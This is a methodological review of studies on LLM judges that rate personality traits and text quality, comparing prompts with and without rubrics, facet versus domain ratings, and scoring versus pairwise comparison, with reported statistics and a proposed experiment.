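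The figures in *Can ChatGPT read who you are?* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2023) don't clearly support its conclusion that describing the traits made GPT-3.5 more accurate. The study used four letters from each of 155 Czech participants, including a job application and an apology. GPT-3.5 scored each letter with and without a description of the trait, and with the scoring instruction placed either before or after the letter. Across the five traits and two placements, adding the description increased the typical error against the writers' self-reports in seven of ten comparisons.

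The description mostly changed the model's bias. When the instruction came after the letter, adding the description reduced the number of letters GPT-3.5 correctly identified as written by people low in extraversion from 13 to 2 of 168. For people high in extraversion, the number rose from 182 to 216 of 260. This looks like the same shift toward "present" that Di Cursi and colleagues found, but the ratings for neuroticism shifted the other way. The number of letters correctly identified as written by people high in neuroticism fell from 62 to 21 of 200. For these two traits, the description seems to have strengthened the model's tendency to give flattering scores. Openness doesn't fit that pattern, because its average score fell.

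Moving the instruction sometimes changed the results more than describing the trait did. Without a description, GPT-3.5 recognized 15 of 316 letters by people high in openness when the instruction came first, and 201 when it came last. Researchers who compare one short prompt with one long prompt could easily mistake an effect like this for an effect of the rubric.

Two people also rated every letter, which gave Derner and colleagues some of the data needed to test trait expression. But they compared the ratings from both readers and GPT-3.5 with the questionnaires, so their results don't show whether the descriptions brought the model's ratings closer to the readers'.

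Telling a model what evidence to use can change its explanations without improving its scores. *LEX-EC* (Harbison and Goel, 2026) tested five models, including the newer GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with two prompts. One was plain, and the other told the model to favor evidence from a writer's language and emotional tone over topics or demographic details, but didn't describe the traits. With the second prompt, the share of GPT-4o-mini's explanations for extraversion that cited only the favored kind of evidence rose from 50% to 68%, according to a single coder. Yet neither prompt consistently produced scores that agreed better with self-reports across the models.

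### Tests against human ratings of other qualities

Criteria helped more when researchers measured agreement with people who rated the same texts, although those people rated quality, not personality. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B score answers to tasks such as instruction following and reasoning. The full prompt contained human-written criteria, with a description of each score from 1 to 5, and a reference answer that deserved a 5. The researchers then removed the criteria, the reference answer or both.

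The table gives the correlation between human scores and the average of five runs, followed by the runs' consistency, measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for random scores.

| Prompt contains | GPT-4o: agreement | GPT-4o: consistency | Llama: agreement | Llama: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and model answer | .67 | .91 | .64 | .81 |
| Criteria only | .64 | .92 | .58 | .82 |
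| Model answer only | .59 | .91 | .56 | .81 |
| Neither | .49 | .90 | .35 | .76 |

Without either, GPT-4o's agreement with humans fell by .18 but its consistency fell by only .01, so a builder who checked only whether scores repeat would have missed almost all of the loss in agreement. On a second set of tasks, designed to mislead judges into giving bad answers high scores, removing the criteria lowered consistency somewhat more, from .87 to .84 for GPT-4o and from .77 to .73 for Llama.

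These results don't apply directly to traits. In Yamauchi and colleagues' scheme, the criteria include both the general statement of what to assess and the descriptions of the scores. Without them, the prompt may not specify which quality to rate, whereas a prompt that gives only a trait's name, such as "warmth", still does. Criteria written for a specific task can also reveal what a correct answer contains, but traits have no correct answer.

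They did test one feature of anchored rubrics separately, and found that describing only scores 1 and 5 gave about the same agreement and consistency as describing all five. If this holds for traits, a builder could leave out the middle anchors, which are probably the hardest to write.

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* provides the best test with current models, because its ten LLM judges rated sentences that 10 or 15 people had also rated. The shortest prompt gave a minimal instruction and the scale. A second prompt added detail and three scored examples. The longest also added descriptions of the points on the scale, scoring principles, a reasoning procedure and more examples.

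The extra material made no difference for sentiment, where alpha between judges and humans was .96 with every prompt. For toxicity, alpha rose from .91 with the shortest prompt to .94 with the longest, and the average error in level fell from .21 to .12 points on a seven-point scale. Longer prompts helped partly by reducing an error on one scale. Judges who scored toxicity from −3 to 3 rated it too high, perhaps because they read 0 as "neutral".

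People agreed less about toxicity than about sentiment (.68 versus .86), so fuller prompts may help more when readers disagree about what they are rating. Readers often disagree about traits too, so rubrics may help there as well. But the scored examples came from the same human survey as the test sentences, so the judges may have learned how these particular people used the scale and not much about toxicity.

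The same study shows that extra detail doesn't always make judges more generous. When the judges marked exam answers as correct or incorrect, the share of their errors in which they passed a wrong answer fell by 28.9 percentage points with detailed prompts, while accuracy hardly changed. Di Cursi and colleagues' enriched prompt had made judges more likely to say yes, so the direction of the bias seems to depend on what the extra text emphasizes.

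### Reference examples

There is little evidence on reference examples alone. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Good Personality Recognizer?*, compared prompts with no example to prompts with one, a text labeled high or low on each of the five traits. One example can show only one level of each trait, so the judge learns more about the answer format than about the scale.

They drew three examples at random, ran the test with each and averaged the results. Averaging makes the comparison fairer but hides how much the result depends on which example a builder picks. The results were again checked against self-reports. Di Cursi and colleagues report that the methods Ji and colleagues proposed had an accuracy between .5 and .6 on the essays, where guessing would give about .5.

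The model answer in Yamauchi and colleagues' prompts is also a kind of reference example. Including it raised GPT-4o's correlation with humans from .64 to .67 when the prompt contained criteria, and from .49 to .59 when it didn't. An example may therefore matter most when the prompt gives the judge little other guidance. But the model answer always represented the top score, so these results don't show whether examples from the middle of the scale help.

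None of these studies varied the number of examples, their order or their range of scores while holding the rest of the prompt constant. The longest prompt in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* had more examples than the second, but it also had anchors and a reasoning procedure. Its examples were also easy cases, because the researchers preferred sentences on which people agreed. Moving the instruction in Derner and colleagues' prompts had an effect, which is a reason to try examples in several orders before trusting any one order.

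### The results for RULERS

Hong and colleagues tested RULERS, the protocol that locks a rubric and checks the judge's quotations, with four models on four sets of texts. They measured its agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that penalizes each error by the square of its size. RULERS beat all four rival methods in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and text set. The exceptions were the two Llama models on summaries.

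RULERS adjusts its scores using 200 human-scored texts, which the other methods hadn't used. Hong and colleagues therefore applied the same adjustment to those methods, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In the table, "direct scoring" means giving the judge the rubric and asking for one score.

| Texts | Direct scoring | Direct scoring, adjusted | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argumentative essays | .46 | .54 | .71 |
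| Summaries | .33 | .37 | .40 |
| Essays by English learners | .24 | .34 | .53 |
| Sentences written from data | .49 | .56 | .61 |

The adjustment alone closed between a third and just over half of the gap. The remaining lead is large for both kinds of essay but about one standard error for summaries. With only 50 human-scored texts, adjusted direct scoring did better than RULERS on summaries (.36 versus .28).

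Every method in this comparison had the rubric, so the results compare ways of applying a rubric and don't test whether having one helps. They also don't show that breaking a rubric into small items is enough. CheckEval, another method, which turns criteria into a checklist, beat direct scoring in only nine of the 16 combinations before any adjustment. RULERS also gives its regression several scores and other signals, while direct scoring supplies one number, so some of RULERS's advantage may come from the extra inputs.

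Hong and colleagues also reversed the order of the rubric and paraphrased it. They report that RULERS' agreement with humans stayed relatively stable, while methods that relied on the raw rubric tended to shift more. This is useful evidence on sensitivity to wording, but the scores of individual texts could have changed even if overall agreement held steady. Matching the final scores to the human distribution may also explain some of the stability, since it removes any general shift toward high or low scores.

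Weaker models seem to gain the most from structure. On the argumentative essays, direct scoring gave kappas from .20 for the smallest Llama model to .48 for the largest, while RULERS gave kappas between .68 and .72 for all four models. Llama's scoring also worsened more than GPT-4o's when Yamauchi and colleagues removed the criteria and model answer. Results from a small or old model may therefore overstate how much a rubric would help a current one.

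### Predicting verdicts from the rubric alone

A rubric can help only if the judge applies it to the text. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) question whether judges do this. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, decide whether answers to health and research questions met particular criteria. They trained a classifier to predict these verdicts from the criterion, without the question or the answer. It did better than chance, scoring above .5 and sometimes above .8 after they adjusted for unequal numbers of passes and failures.

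Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria, because some criteria are easier to meet than others. Most answers will satisfy "uses complete sentences", and few will satisfy "gives the correct starting dose of a second drug". This predictability therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the judge ignored the answers.

Bagaria and colleagues recognized this and ran two further tests. In the first, they gave the judge the same criterion with one answer written to meet it and another written to violate it. The verdict changed as it should in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. In the second, they kept the answer and reversed the meaning of the criterion. The verdict changed for 16.8% of answers by one model and 32.2% of answers by another.

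The results of these tests are more worrying than the classifier's, because differences in difficulty between criteria can't explain why a judge fails to respond to a change within a pair. But another small model wrote the contrasting answers and the reversed criteria, and some may not have been true opposites despite a manual check. Bagaria and colleagues say they haven't established causality. Larger judges may respond better.

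The reverse-worded rubric described earlier would not work with a trait judge that failed in this way. Suppose the judge gives a reply 4 for assertiveness and 4 again for deference because it hasn't noticed that the scale is reversed. Subtracting the second score from 6 gives 2, so the average is 3. Every reply would average 3 in the same way, whatever its first score. A builder should check that scores on the two rubrics move in opposite directions before averaging them.

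### An experiment that would decide the question

None of the studies above checks both a prompt that only names the trait and an anchored rubric against observers' ratings of trait expression in the same texts. Feng and colleagues' judge used a rubric and agreed closely with experts, but there is no agreement figure for a short prompt on the same replies.

A suitable experiment would name the trait in every prompt and test all eight combinations of including or omitting a definition, anchors and reference examples. Comparing the four prompts with anchors to the four without would show the average effect of anchors, and comparing individual prompts would show whether anchors still help when the judge also has examples. Each prompt should have three wordings, with the instruction in the same place, so that the result doesn't depend on one phrasing.

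The texts should be replies from several chatbots to the same messages, including many that show the trait moderately. About 400 replies would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correlation from .60 to .65, if the scores from the two prompts correlate at .9. Ten people who have seen only the trait's name would rate each reply. Their average rating would have a reliability of .81 if one person's ratings have a reliability of .30. A second group would rate the replies with the full rubric.

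With one small judge and two strong ones, a single run of the experiment would take 28,800 calls. The researchers would report the share of valid answers, the consistency across wordings, the average error in level, and the correlation with each group of observers. For prompts with examples, they could also compare two examples with ten, extreme scores with a full range, and different orders.

Scored examples require human ratings, so researchers should also use those ratings to correct the overall level of scores from judges without examples. Otherwise the experiment would partly measure the value of having human data.

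If a prompt that gives only the trait's name produces scores that match the first group of observers as well as any other prompt's scores do, short prompts are enough for ordinary trait ratings, as their defenders claim. If anchors improve agreement only with the group that used the rubric, they have led the judge to score a different version of the trait. If only the small judge improves, a builder would do better to pay for a stronger model than to write a longer rubric.

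## Whether to rate facets or whole domains

A builder who wants an extraversion score can ask the judge for one directly, or ask for separate ratings of warmth, assertiveness and the other facets and average them.

Supporters of facet ratings argue that facets are closer to behavior. When a chatbot tells a tenant to write to his landlord today, a judge can point to the words that make the reply assertive, but calling it "extraverted" requires another inference. Errors in separate ratings also partly cancel when the ratings are averaged. For example, an apology might make the judge rate warmth too high, while a "please" makes it rate assertiveness too low.

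Supporters of domain ratings point out that they require fewer judgments. Rating 1,000 replies on five domains takes 5,000 ratings, while rating them on six facets per domain takes 30,000. A domain judge can also use evidence that fits no facet. Many readers would find a long, chatty reply extraverted, but talkativeness isn't one of the six facets of extraversion in the NEO-PI-R, a widely used questionnaire. Facet lists also differ, so the same reply could get different extraversion scores depending on the list used. The NEO-PI-R includes warmth in extraversion, while the BFI-2, a 2017 questionnaire, divides extraversion into sociability, assertiveness and energy level.

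### Breadth, precision and shared errors

Personality psychologists call a measure's breadth its bandwidth and its precision its fidelity. With a fixed number of questions, a broader measure is usually less precise. The usual measure of precision is composite reliability, calculated with the Spearman-Brown formula using the mean correlation between ratings in place of the reliability of one rating.

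Six facet ratings of extraversion with a mean intercorrelation of .30 have a composite reliability of .72. Six questions about gregariousness alone might correlate at .70, which would give a reliability of .93. The narrower score is more reliable, but it leaves out most of extraversion.

To see how this affects accuracy, suppose that 30% of the variance in each rating comes from the domain, 40% from the facet and 30% from random error. These proportions produce both intercorrelations above. Now suppose that two-thirds of the error variance comes instead from a general impression of the reply, which affects all six facet ratings equally. The mean intercorrelation rises from .30 to .50.

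| Six ratings | Composite reliability | Correlation with the domain |
|---|---|---|
| One facet, six questions | .93 | .63 |
| Six facets, partly shared errors | .86 | .72 |
| Six facets, independent errors | .72 | .85 |

The most reliable score is the least accurate measure of the domain, so a builder who chose a method by reliability alone would pick the wrong one. The reliability formula counts shared errors as signal, as it does when judges on a panel share a bias, and averaging can't remove those errors.

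A composite reliability of .72 can also be an underestimate. The formula counts the facet-specific 40% as error, but a researcher who defines extraversion as the average of these six facets would count that 40% as part of the trait. Under that definition, repeating the six ratings would give a reliability of .88 if their errors are independent.

Rating every facet in one prompt makes shared errors more likely, because the judge can form one impression and fit all its scores to it. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested for this halo effect in essay scoring. After using a statistical model to remove differences in overall essay quality and in the judges' severity, Sunkavalli measured how strongly the remaining errors on an essay's separate qualities were correlated. Scoring each quality in a separate call halved this halo effect. The test was exploratory and didn't involve personality,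 but a builder can cheaply repeat it on a sample of replies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also has its judges assess one criterion at a time in its main tests, citing evidence of halo effects in both people and language models.

### Questionnaire items as a way to rate text

A high composite reliability can prove little, as an early system for assessing chatbots shows. In *LMLPA*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) rewrote the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory as open questions about a language model's own writing. For example, an item about having an assertive personality became a question about how much the model tends to use confident and assertive words. GPT-4-Turbo scored each answer from 1 to 5 in a separate call, and the researchers averaged the scores for each domain.

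Three people also rated 44 of the answers, and the intraclass correlation among the four raters was .83. But the instructions required a word such as "always" or "rarely" in each answer, which made the answers easier to score. The answers also described the model's writing, so they resemble a self-report more than trait expression in ordinary replies.

Zheng and colleagues then collected 250 sets of answers from GPT-4-Turbo under different assigned personas. Composite reliability, which they calculated as Cronbach's alpha, ranged from .87 to .94 across the domains. Yet a components analysis, which groups items whose scores rise and fall together, produced four groups instead of the five expected from the Big Five. Conscientiousness had an alpha of .92, but its nine items were split among three groups, dominated by openness, neuroticism and agreeableness. Separate calls didn't prevent this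 overlap, which may have come from the answers rather than the judge, since a persona can change several traits at once.

### ActTraitBench

*ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compares how language models describe themselves with how they make decisions. Each of its short scenarios targets one facet of the BFI-2. In the scenario for aesthetic sensitivity, the participant is buying a plain metal cup for 99 points and can add artwork that doesn't make the cup work any better. The participant says how many extra points the artwork is worth, from 0 to 99, and explains the choice in about 50 words. The judge, GPT-5.4, sees the scenario, a definition of the facet, related questionnaire items and criteria for each level, and scores the response from 1 to 5.

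The researchers checked that each scenario measured the intended facet by trying it on people who had also filled in the BFI-2. If the judge's scores didn't correlate significantly with the self-reports for that facet, they revised the scenario and collected new responses. After three rounds they had working scenarios for 11 of the 15 facets, with rank correlations from .21 for trust to .54 for productiveness.

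The weaker correlations may be partly luck. Nine of the scenarios had 94 participants, enough for a correlation of about .20 to be significant. Revising scenarios until they pass also makes it more likely that some results are significant by chance. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this selection may have affected the correlations, and they recommend testing the scenarios on new participants.

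Their results somewhat support averaging facets. Seven of the 11 facet correlations were below .38, while the correlations for whole domains ranged from .38 to .56. The two agreeableness facets, for instance, reached only .28 and .21 separately. Some of this gain probably comes from the questionnaire, since self-reports also become more reliable with more items.

Yang and colleagues used quantile mapping to match the facet scores to the distribution of human questionnaire scores before averaging them into domains. The last stage of RULERS adjusts essay scores in a similar way. Suppose 20% of the judge's assertiveness scores are below 4 and 60% are 4 or below. A score of 4 then covers the 20th to the 60th percentile, so the researchers replace it with the average human self-report score between those percentiles, perhaps 3.1. They did this separately for each facet, then averaged three facets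 for neuroticism and two for each other domain.

If the judge scores one facet generously, the mapping keeps that facet from inflating the domain score. But the mapping never reverses the order of two responses on a facet, so it can't remove an error that all the facets share. For example, if the judge gives well-written responses higher scores on every facet, they will still have higher scores after the mapping.

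Four people checked the judge's scores on 200 responses from five of the scenarios, half from humans and half from language models. The judge matched the median human score exactly 64% of the time and was within one point 98.5% of the time, with a quadratic weighted kappa of .91. This is strong evidence that GPT-5.4 can apply a facet rubric as people do, although the number in each response may have made the task easier. The four people used the judge's rubric, so the check doesn't show what other readers would see. Yang and colleagues didn't ask the judge for direct domain scores, so we can't tell whether those would have been worse.

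### Direct comparisons

Few studies compare the two approaches on the same texts. Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) made a similar comparison using 102 interviews in *Investigating Large Language Models in Inferring Personality Traits from User Conversations*. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini either scored the five domains directly or scored ten questionnaire items, two per domain, which the researchers used to calculate the domain scores. They conclude that scoring the items first is more accurate.

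Their evidence for this is weak. They relied mainly on the gap between the models' average scores and the average self-reports, but a judge that gave everyone the average self-report would have no gap. The results were mixed even by this measure. For extraversion, scoring items first reduced GPT-4o mini's gap from 0.58 to 0.25 points but increased GPT-4o's from 0.51 to 0.60. The correlations between direct domain scores and self-reports ran from −.09 to .20, so the direct method barely tracked differences between speakers. The researchers also removed punctuation and common words from the transcripts, which may have removed some evidence of personality.

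The study didn't quite test facets, either. Its items were general statements such as "Is generally trusting", and its prompt for direct domain scores already listed facets. Piastra and Catellani found that listing facets barely changed GPT-4o's scores, but the model still gave only domain scores, so that finding doesn't settle whether to rate facets or whole domains.

A proper test would compare facet and domain scores with observers' ratings of the same texts, using the same number of model calls for each method. Otherwise, six facet ratings might beat one domain rating simply because there are more of them.

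*A Computational Framework for Interpretable Text-Based Personality Assessment from Social Media* describes a compromise between rating facets and rating whole domains. Software picks up to three of a person's statements for each facet, and a human or language-model judge reads the whole list before giving one domain rating. The judge has to look at evidence for every facet where the software found some, but can decide how much each statement matters. This avoids rating each facet separately, but the judge can't use evidence that the software left out.

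### Which facets show up in text

Averaging facets with equal weight makes most sense if the text reveals them about equally well. In *FACET*, Arumugam, Parekh and colleagues (2026) found large differences between facets in life-story interviews with 1,332 Americans aged 55 to 64. They trained a model to predict the speakers' self-reports from word counts and embeddings (numerical representations) of the transcripts, rather than prompting a judge.

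The researchers measured success on each facet by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen high scorer a higher value than a randomly chosen low scorer. Guessing gives .50. AUC for the 30 facets ranged from .56 for modesty to .74 for values, a facet of openness. Trust and modesty are both facets of agreeableness, but trust reached .71. Warmth reached .66 and assertiveness .69.

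At the domain level, the model explained 33% of the variance in openness, 18% in conscientiousness, 15% in extraversion, 7% in agreeableness and 1% in neuroticism. This order may not hold for other methods. Arumugam and colleagues note that another study of interviews from the same project recovered neuroticism and extraversion best.

Which facets are hard to detect also seems to depend on the kind of text. Dos Santos and Paraboni (2018), in *Personality facets recognition from text*, trained classifiers for ten facets on Brazilian Facebook posts and had the most trouble with compliance and depression. In the life stories, each of these was the second-easiest facet to predict in its domain.

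*FACET* doesn't settle whether going through facets improves domain scores. The full model beat a simpler one without facets in four of the five domains, but it also processed the text differently. When the researchers trained the facet part first and then fixed it in place, the model did worse than the simpler one in four domains. Letting the model weight facets unequally gave slightly better predictions than a plain average in every domain. These differences come from one test group of 266 people, so a builder shouldn't copy the weights, but learning new ones may be worthwhile when human ratings are available.

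### When a reply shows nothing of a facet

An interview of 2,500 words may touch on most facets, but a three-sentence chatbot reply won't. The "no evidence" option described earlier helps only if the judge uses it correctly. Yang and colleagues point out that when an expected trait doesn't appear, the task may have offered little opportunity to show it.

Before scoring a facet, the judge should decide whether the conversation gave the chatbot a chance to show it. A tenant's complaint about a lost deposit is a chance to show sympathy, so a reply that only states the legal deadline should get a low score for warmth. If the conversation offered no such chance, the judge should leave warmth blank.

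Scoring facets with no evidence as 3 pulls the domain scores of short replies toward the middle. For example, a reply that scores 4 for warmth and 4 for assertiveness but has no evidence on the other four facets would get an extraversion score of 3.3. Averaging only the two rated facets gives 4, but with a mean intercorrelation of .30, their composite reliability is just .46. The builder should report how many facets each score rests on. If a reply shows only assertiveness, it is better to report an assertiveness score than to call it extraversion. Asking for a domain rating doesn't solve the problem, because the rating would rest on the same limited evidence and wouldn't show which facets were missing.

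Averages over different facets also aren't directly comparable. Suppose replies typically score 4.2 for warmth and 3.4 for assertiveness. One reply shows only warmth and scores 4.0, while another shows only assertiveness and scores 3.8. The first score is higher, but it is 0.2 below its facet's average, while the second is 0.4 above. Subtracting each facet's average before combining the scores corrects for this.

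A builder comparing chatbots can fill many of the gaps by averaging each facet's scores over all the replies that show it, and then averaging across facets. The builder can also choose messages that give the chatbots a chance to show each facet. The resulting scores will describe behavior in those situations, which may differ from behavior in everyday use.

When the subjects are people, the researcher may be able to ask them for more information. In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026), a language model interviewed participants and could follow up on ambiguous answers. Its scores correlated with questionnaire scores at .38 to .58. The paper suggests that follow-up questions may explain why these correlations are higher than those from earlier studies of existing text, but different participants and questions could also explain the difference.

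Some facets may go unscored whatever the researcher asks. Yang and colleagues ended up without a working scenario for energy level, which they think may be hard to capture in text-only decisions. Researchers should note when an extraversion score leaves out energy level.

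## Whether comparisons beat scores

Comparing texts takes far more computation than scoring them. Under the usual guideline of 10,000 pairs for 1,000 replies, a judge that sees every pair in both orders reads 40 times as much text as one that scores each reply once. A builder who scores instead can use the saved computation for more judges or repeated runs, so a fair test gives both methods the same budget.

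The answer also depends on whether the builder wants to rank replies, flag those that are too cold to send, or measure a change. To claim that training made a chatbot warmer, for instance, the builder needs a scale that stays the same between measurements.

### Agreement between two judges of advice

The evidence closest to trait rating comes from *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026). The researchers found that leading language models reassure nearly everyone who asks for personal advice, while people also challenge the asker or stick to practical help. To train a model to vary its approach as people do, the team needed judges that could recognize which approach a reply took.

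The judges rated two dimensions. Hedonic impact runs from challenging to soothing, so it resembles warmth. Agency and reality orientation measures how well a reply helps the person see the situation clearly and make an informed choice. A reply scores low on this second dimension if it blindly agrees with a woman's complaints or simply orders her to leave her husband.

Kumar and colleagues wanted to find the replies closest in approach to a highly rated human reply. In separate scoring, the judge rated each reply on its own, using a three-point scale for hedonic impact and a five-point scale for agency, and software calculated how far each candidate's scores were from the human reply's. In comparison, the judge read each candidate alongside the human reply and graded the difference on each dimension from −2 to +2. Two open models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B, used both methods to judge six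 candidates for each of 300 situations.

| | Separate scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs on which the judges agreed about the direction | .746 | .877 |
| Correlation between the judges | .36 | .71 |
| Calls per reply needed to reach .80 | about 7 | 1.6 |

The last row comes from the Spearman-Brown formula. Because .36 and .71 are correlations between two different models, it applies to averages over judges that differ as much as Gemma and Qwen do. Seven runs of Gemma alone would share Gemma's systematic errors and fall short of .80. The 1.6 may be too low, because Kumar and colleagues averaged comparisons over two orders. If the .71 already includes this averaging, a single pass has a reliability of about .55, and reaching .80 takes 3.3 passes, which is still less than half of seven.

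The gap was wider for pairs that seemed to have a clear winner. When one judge identified such pairs by comparing the texts, the other judge confirmed the winner in 87% or 90% of them, depending on which model did the checking. When the first judge identified them by scoring each text separately, the figures were 53% and 47%.

All these figures measure agreement between models, and two models can agree because they make the same mistake. Kumar and colleagues' small check against people is more reassuring. Comparisons matched the human majority's ranking 73% of the time, and separate scores matched it 63% to 69% of the time. But the raters ranked the replies by how much the asker would want or benefit from them, not by how soothing they were.

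The test also changed more than the format. A three-point scale gives two sympathetic replies the same score even if one is much warmer, while a judge comparing each with a human reply can call one "somewhat warmer" and the other "clearly warmer". A finer scale might have closed part of the gap. When the same judges scored advice quality separately, using five ratings on seven-point scales, their scores correlated at .59 even among replies by a single model. The goal was also to match one particular reply, which favors a judge that can see it.

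Better agreement improved training only modestly. With Gemma as judge, a model trained on replies chosen by comparison took the intended approach 33.4% of the time, versus 32.9% for a model trained on replies chosen by separate scores. With Qwen as judge, the figures were 33.2% and 31.5%. The model trained on comparisons challenged people more often when a challenge was warranted (44% versus 39%, with Gemma as judge), but each figure comes from a single training run.

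### Both formats checked against people

In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested scores and pairwise comparisons against human judgments. They used three qualities that vary by degree: fear of immigration in 334 survey answers, negativity toward opponents in 935 campaign ads, and grandstanding in 3,499 statements from congressional hearings. Fear in a survey answer is fairly close to trait expression because readers judge it from the text alone.

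Online workers had already compared the texts in pairs, and the researchers used a Bradley-Terry model to turn these choices into a human scale. Five open language models then rated each text from 1 to 9 and compared each of the workers' pairs in both orders. The researchers calculated each text's expected score from the ratings and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the comparisons.

The table shows the results for the largest model, Qwen2.5-72B, with five examples in the prompt. The error is the typical distance from the human scale, and both scales run from 0 to 1.

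| Quality | Rank correlation: scores | Rank correlation: comparisons | Error: scores | Error: comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | .87 | .84 | .20 | .16 |
| Negativity of ads | .92 | .87 | .17 | .19 |
| Grandstanding | .66 | .56 | .29 | .19 |

Scores ranked the texts better than comparisons did for all three qualities, although the difference for fear of immigration is within the margin of error. Scoring also took much less computation, since the comparisons used each text in 20 to 40 pairs on average. Doubling the number of pairs for fear of immigration made little difference. The human scale came from paired choices, which should if anything have favored comparisons.

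Comparisons had smaller errors for two of the three qualities, so their spacing was closer to the human scale. This may be partly because a Bradley-Terry model produced both scales.

The scores did this well only because the researchers used token probabilities. When they took the number each model gave, comparisons did better overall because the numbers bunched together. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, gave most of the ads either a 1 or an 8, and it put so much probability on these numbers that using token probabilities hardly changed its scores. Without examples in the prompt, its error on the ads was .29, compared with .13 for Qwen2.5-72B.

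Examples sometimes mattered more than the choice between scores and comparisons. When the smallest Qwen model scored fear of immigration, adding five examples raised the correlation from .63 to .81. Its comparisons, with examples, also reached .81.

Licht and colleagues also checked whether the models or the human scale was wrong when the two disagreed. They selected pairs of survey answers that the models and the scale had ranked in sharply opposite orders, and asked four new annotators to compare them. In the vast majority of cases, the annotators' combined judgment agreed with the models' order. Two of the annotators had co-written the study, and the check covered only the sharpest disagreements about one quality. The result still suggests that some of the models' apparent errors were errors in the human scale.

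Paired choices were more useful as training data. DeBERTa-v3-large, a much smaller model, learned from 2,000 human choices to score texts individually. Its scores for grandstanding correlated with the human scale at .73, compared with .66 for the best prompt. The same model needed more data when the researchers trained it to predict the texts' positions directly. Anyone who already has people's paired choices can therefore train a judge on them that reads each new text only once.

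### What ties cost

When scores bunch together, many texts tie, and the builder can't tell which of them shows more of the trait. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured how much ties hurt a system that generates several replies to a message and sends the one with the highest score. GPT-5 rated the quality of four replies to each of 5,000 messages on a 0–100 scale. It used only about 20 different numbers and gave both replies the same score in 67% of pairs.

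GPT-5's scores correlated with the study's reference scores at .47 across all replies, but at .27 among replies to the same message. Much of the overall correlation arose because some messages drew good replies from every model and others drew bad ones, which doesn't help in choosing among replies to the same message. Picking the reply that GPT-5 scored highest gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect judge would have given.

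GPT-5 could often tell tied replies apart when it saw them together. Landesberg tested both formats on the same 7,000 pairs:

| | Scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Correct when not tied | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Share of the possible improvement achieved | 21.1% | 61.2% |

When GPT-5 gave two replies the same score but their reference scores differed, its comparisons chose the better reply 78.5% of the time, excluding the few cases in which it made no choice. GPT-5 had evidently detected differences that its scores left out. The totals somewhat overstate how well both formats perform, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful reply.

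Recalibrating the scores can't bring these differences back. A formula that changes every 70 to 64 and every 80 to 77 leaves two replies that scored 70 tied at 64. Landesberg recalibrated five judges' scores this way, without changing their order. The correlation with the reference scores rose by about 23% on average, but the choice of replies did not improve. Adding the length of the reply to the formula broke many ties, but the recalibrated scores then put fewer pairs in the right order. Breaking ties by length would also give a trait judge the length bias described in earlier sections.

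Other methods break ties without comparisons. When Landesberg averaged five scores per reply, the share of messages with a tie for first place fell from 99% to 29%, and the best reply won 51.4% of the time instead of 48.4%. In a simulation, rescoring only the top two replies when they were close gave most of this benefit with 7.7 calls per message instead of 20. Landesberg used single numbers from GPT-5, so the results don't show how well the expected score would have done.

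Comparisons lost their advantage over scoring when Landesberg accounted for token use. Scoring four replies takes four calls, while comparing every pair takes six calls with two replies in each. The table shows the share of the possible improvement each method achieved, including a smaller set of comparisons limited to the token budget for scoring.

| Judge | Scores | All six comparisons | Comparisons on the scoring budget |
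|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

This is the most direct test at equal cost, but it used only 100 messages for GPT-4.1-mini and 40 for GPT-5. Both judges did better with fewer comparisons than with more, which suggests that chance played a large part. GPT-5's scores achieved 80% of the possible improvement here but only 21% in the main test, so the two tests must differ in more than format. In an exploratory analysis of 3,741 messages, comparisons instead beat scores by 51% to 21%, but the analysis lacked many of the pairs and didn't equalize cost.

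### Better order or better placement?

Comparisons can also look better than scores because of where their results fall on the scale. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, had GPT-4o-mini judge 232 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, from their titles and abstracts. The model scored each paper from 1 to 10 and also compared papers in pairs, averaging ten comparisons per paper. Huang and Zhou converted the comparisons into Elo ratings. The two methods ranked the papers about equally well. The model's scores had a correlation of .42 with the human reviewers' average scores, and the Elo ratings had a correlation of .41.

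When Huang and Zhou treated a score of 6 or more as an acceptance, separate scores rejected only 4.3% of the papers that reviewers had scored below 6, while comparisons rejected 66.4%. GPT-4o-mini had given 97% of the papers a separate score between 6 and 8. Elo ratings are only relative, so the researchers had rescaled the ratings from the comparisons to run from 1 to 10. This put many papers below 6 regardless of how GPT-4o-mini rated their quality.

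To test how well each method ordered the papers, regardless of where its cutoff fell, Huang and Zhou used all 11,513 scored submissions and moved each cutoff until the method rejected the correct share, 59.5%. Cohen's kappa rose from .004 to .112 for separate scores but barely changed for comparisons, from .076 to .079. Separate scores now did slightly better than comparisons and used three calls per paper instead of 12.5. Both results are poor compared with the .341 agreement between a single reviewer's decisions and those of the other reviewers.

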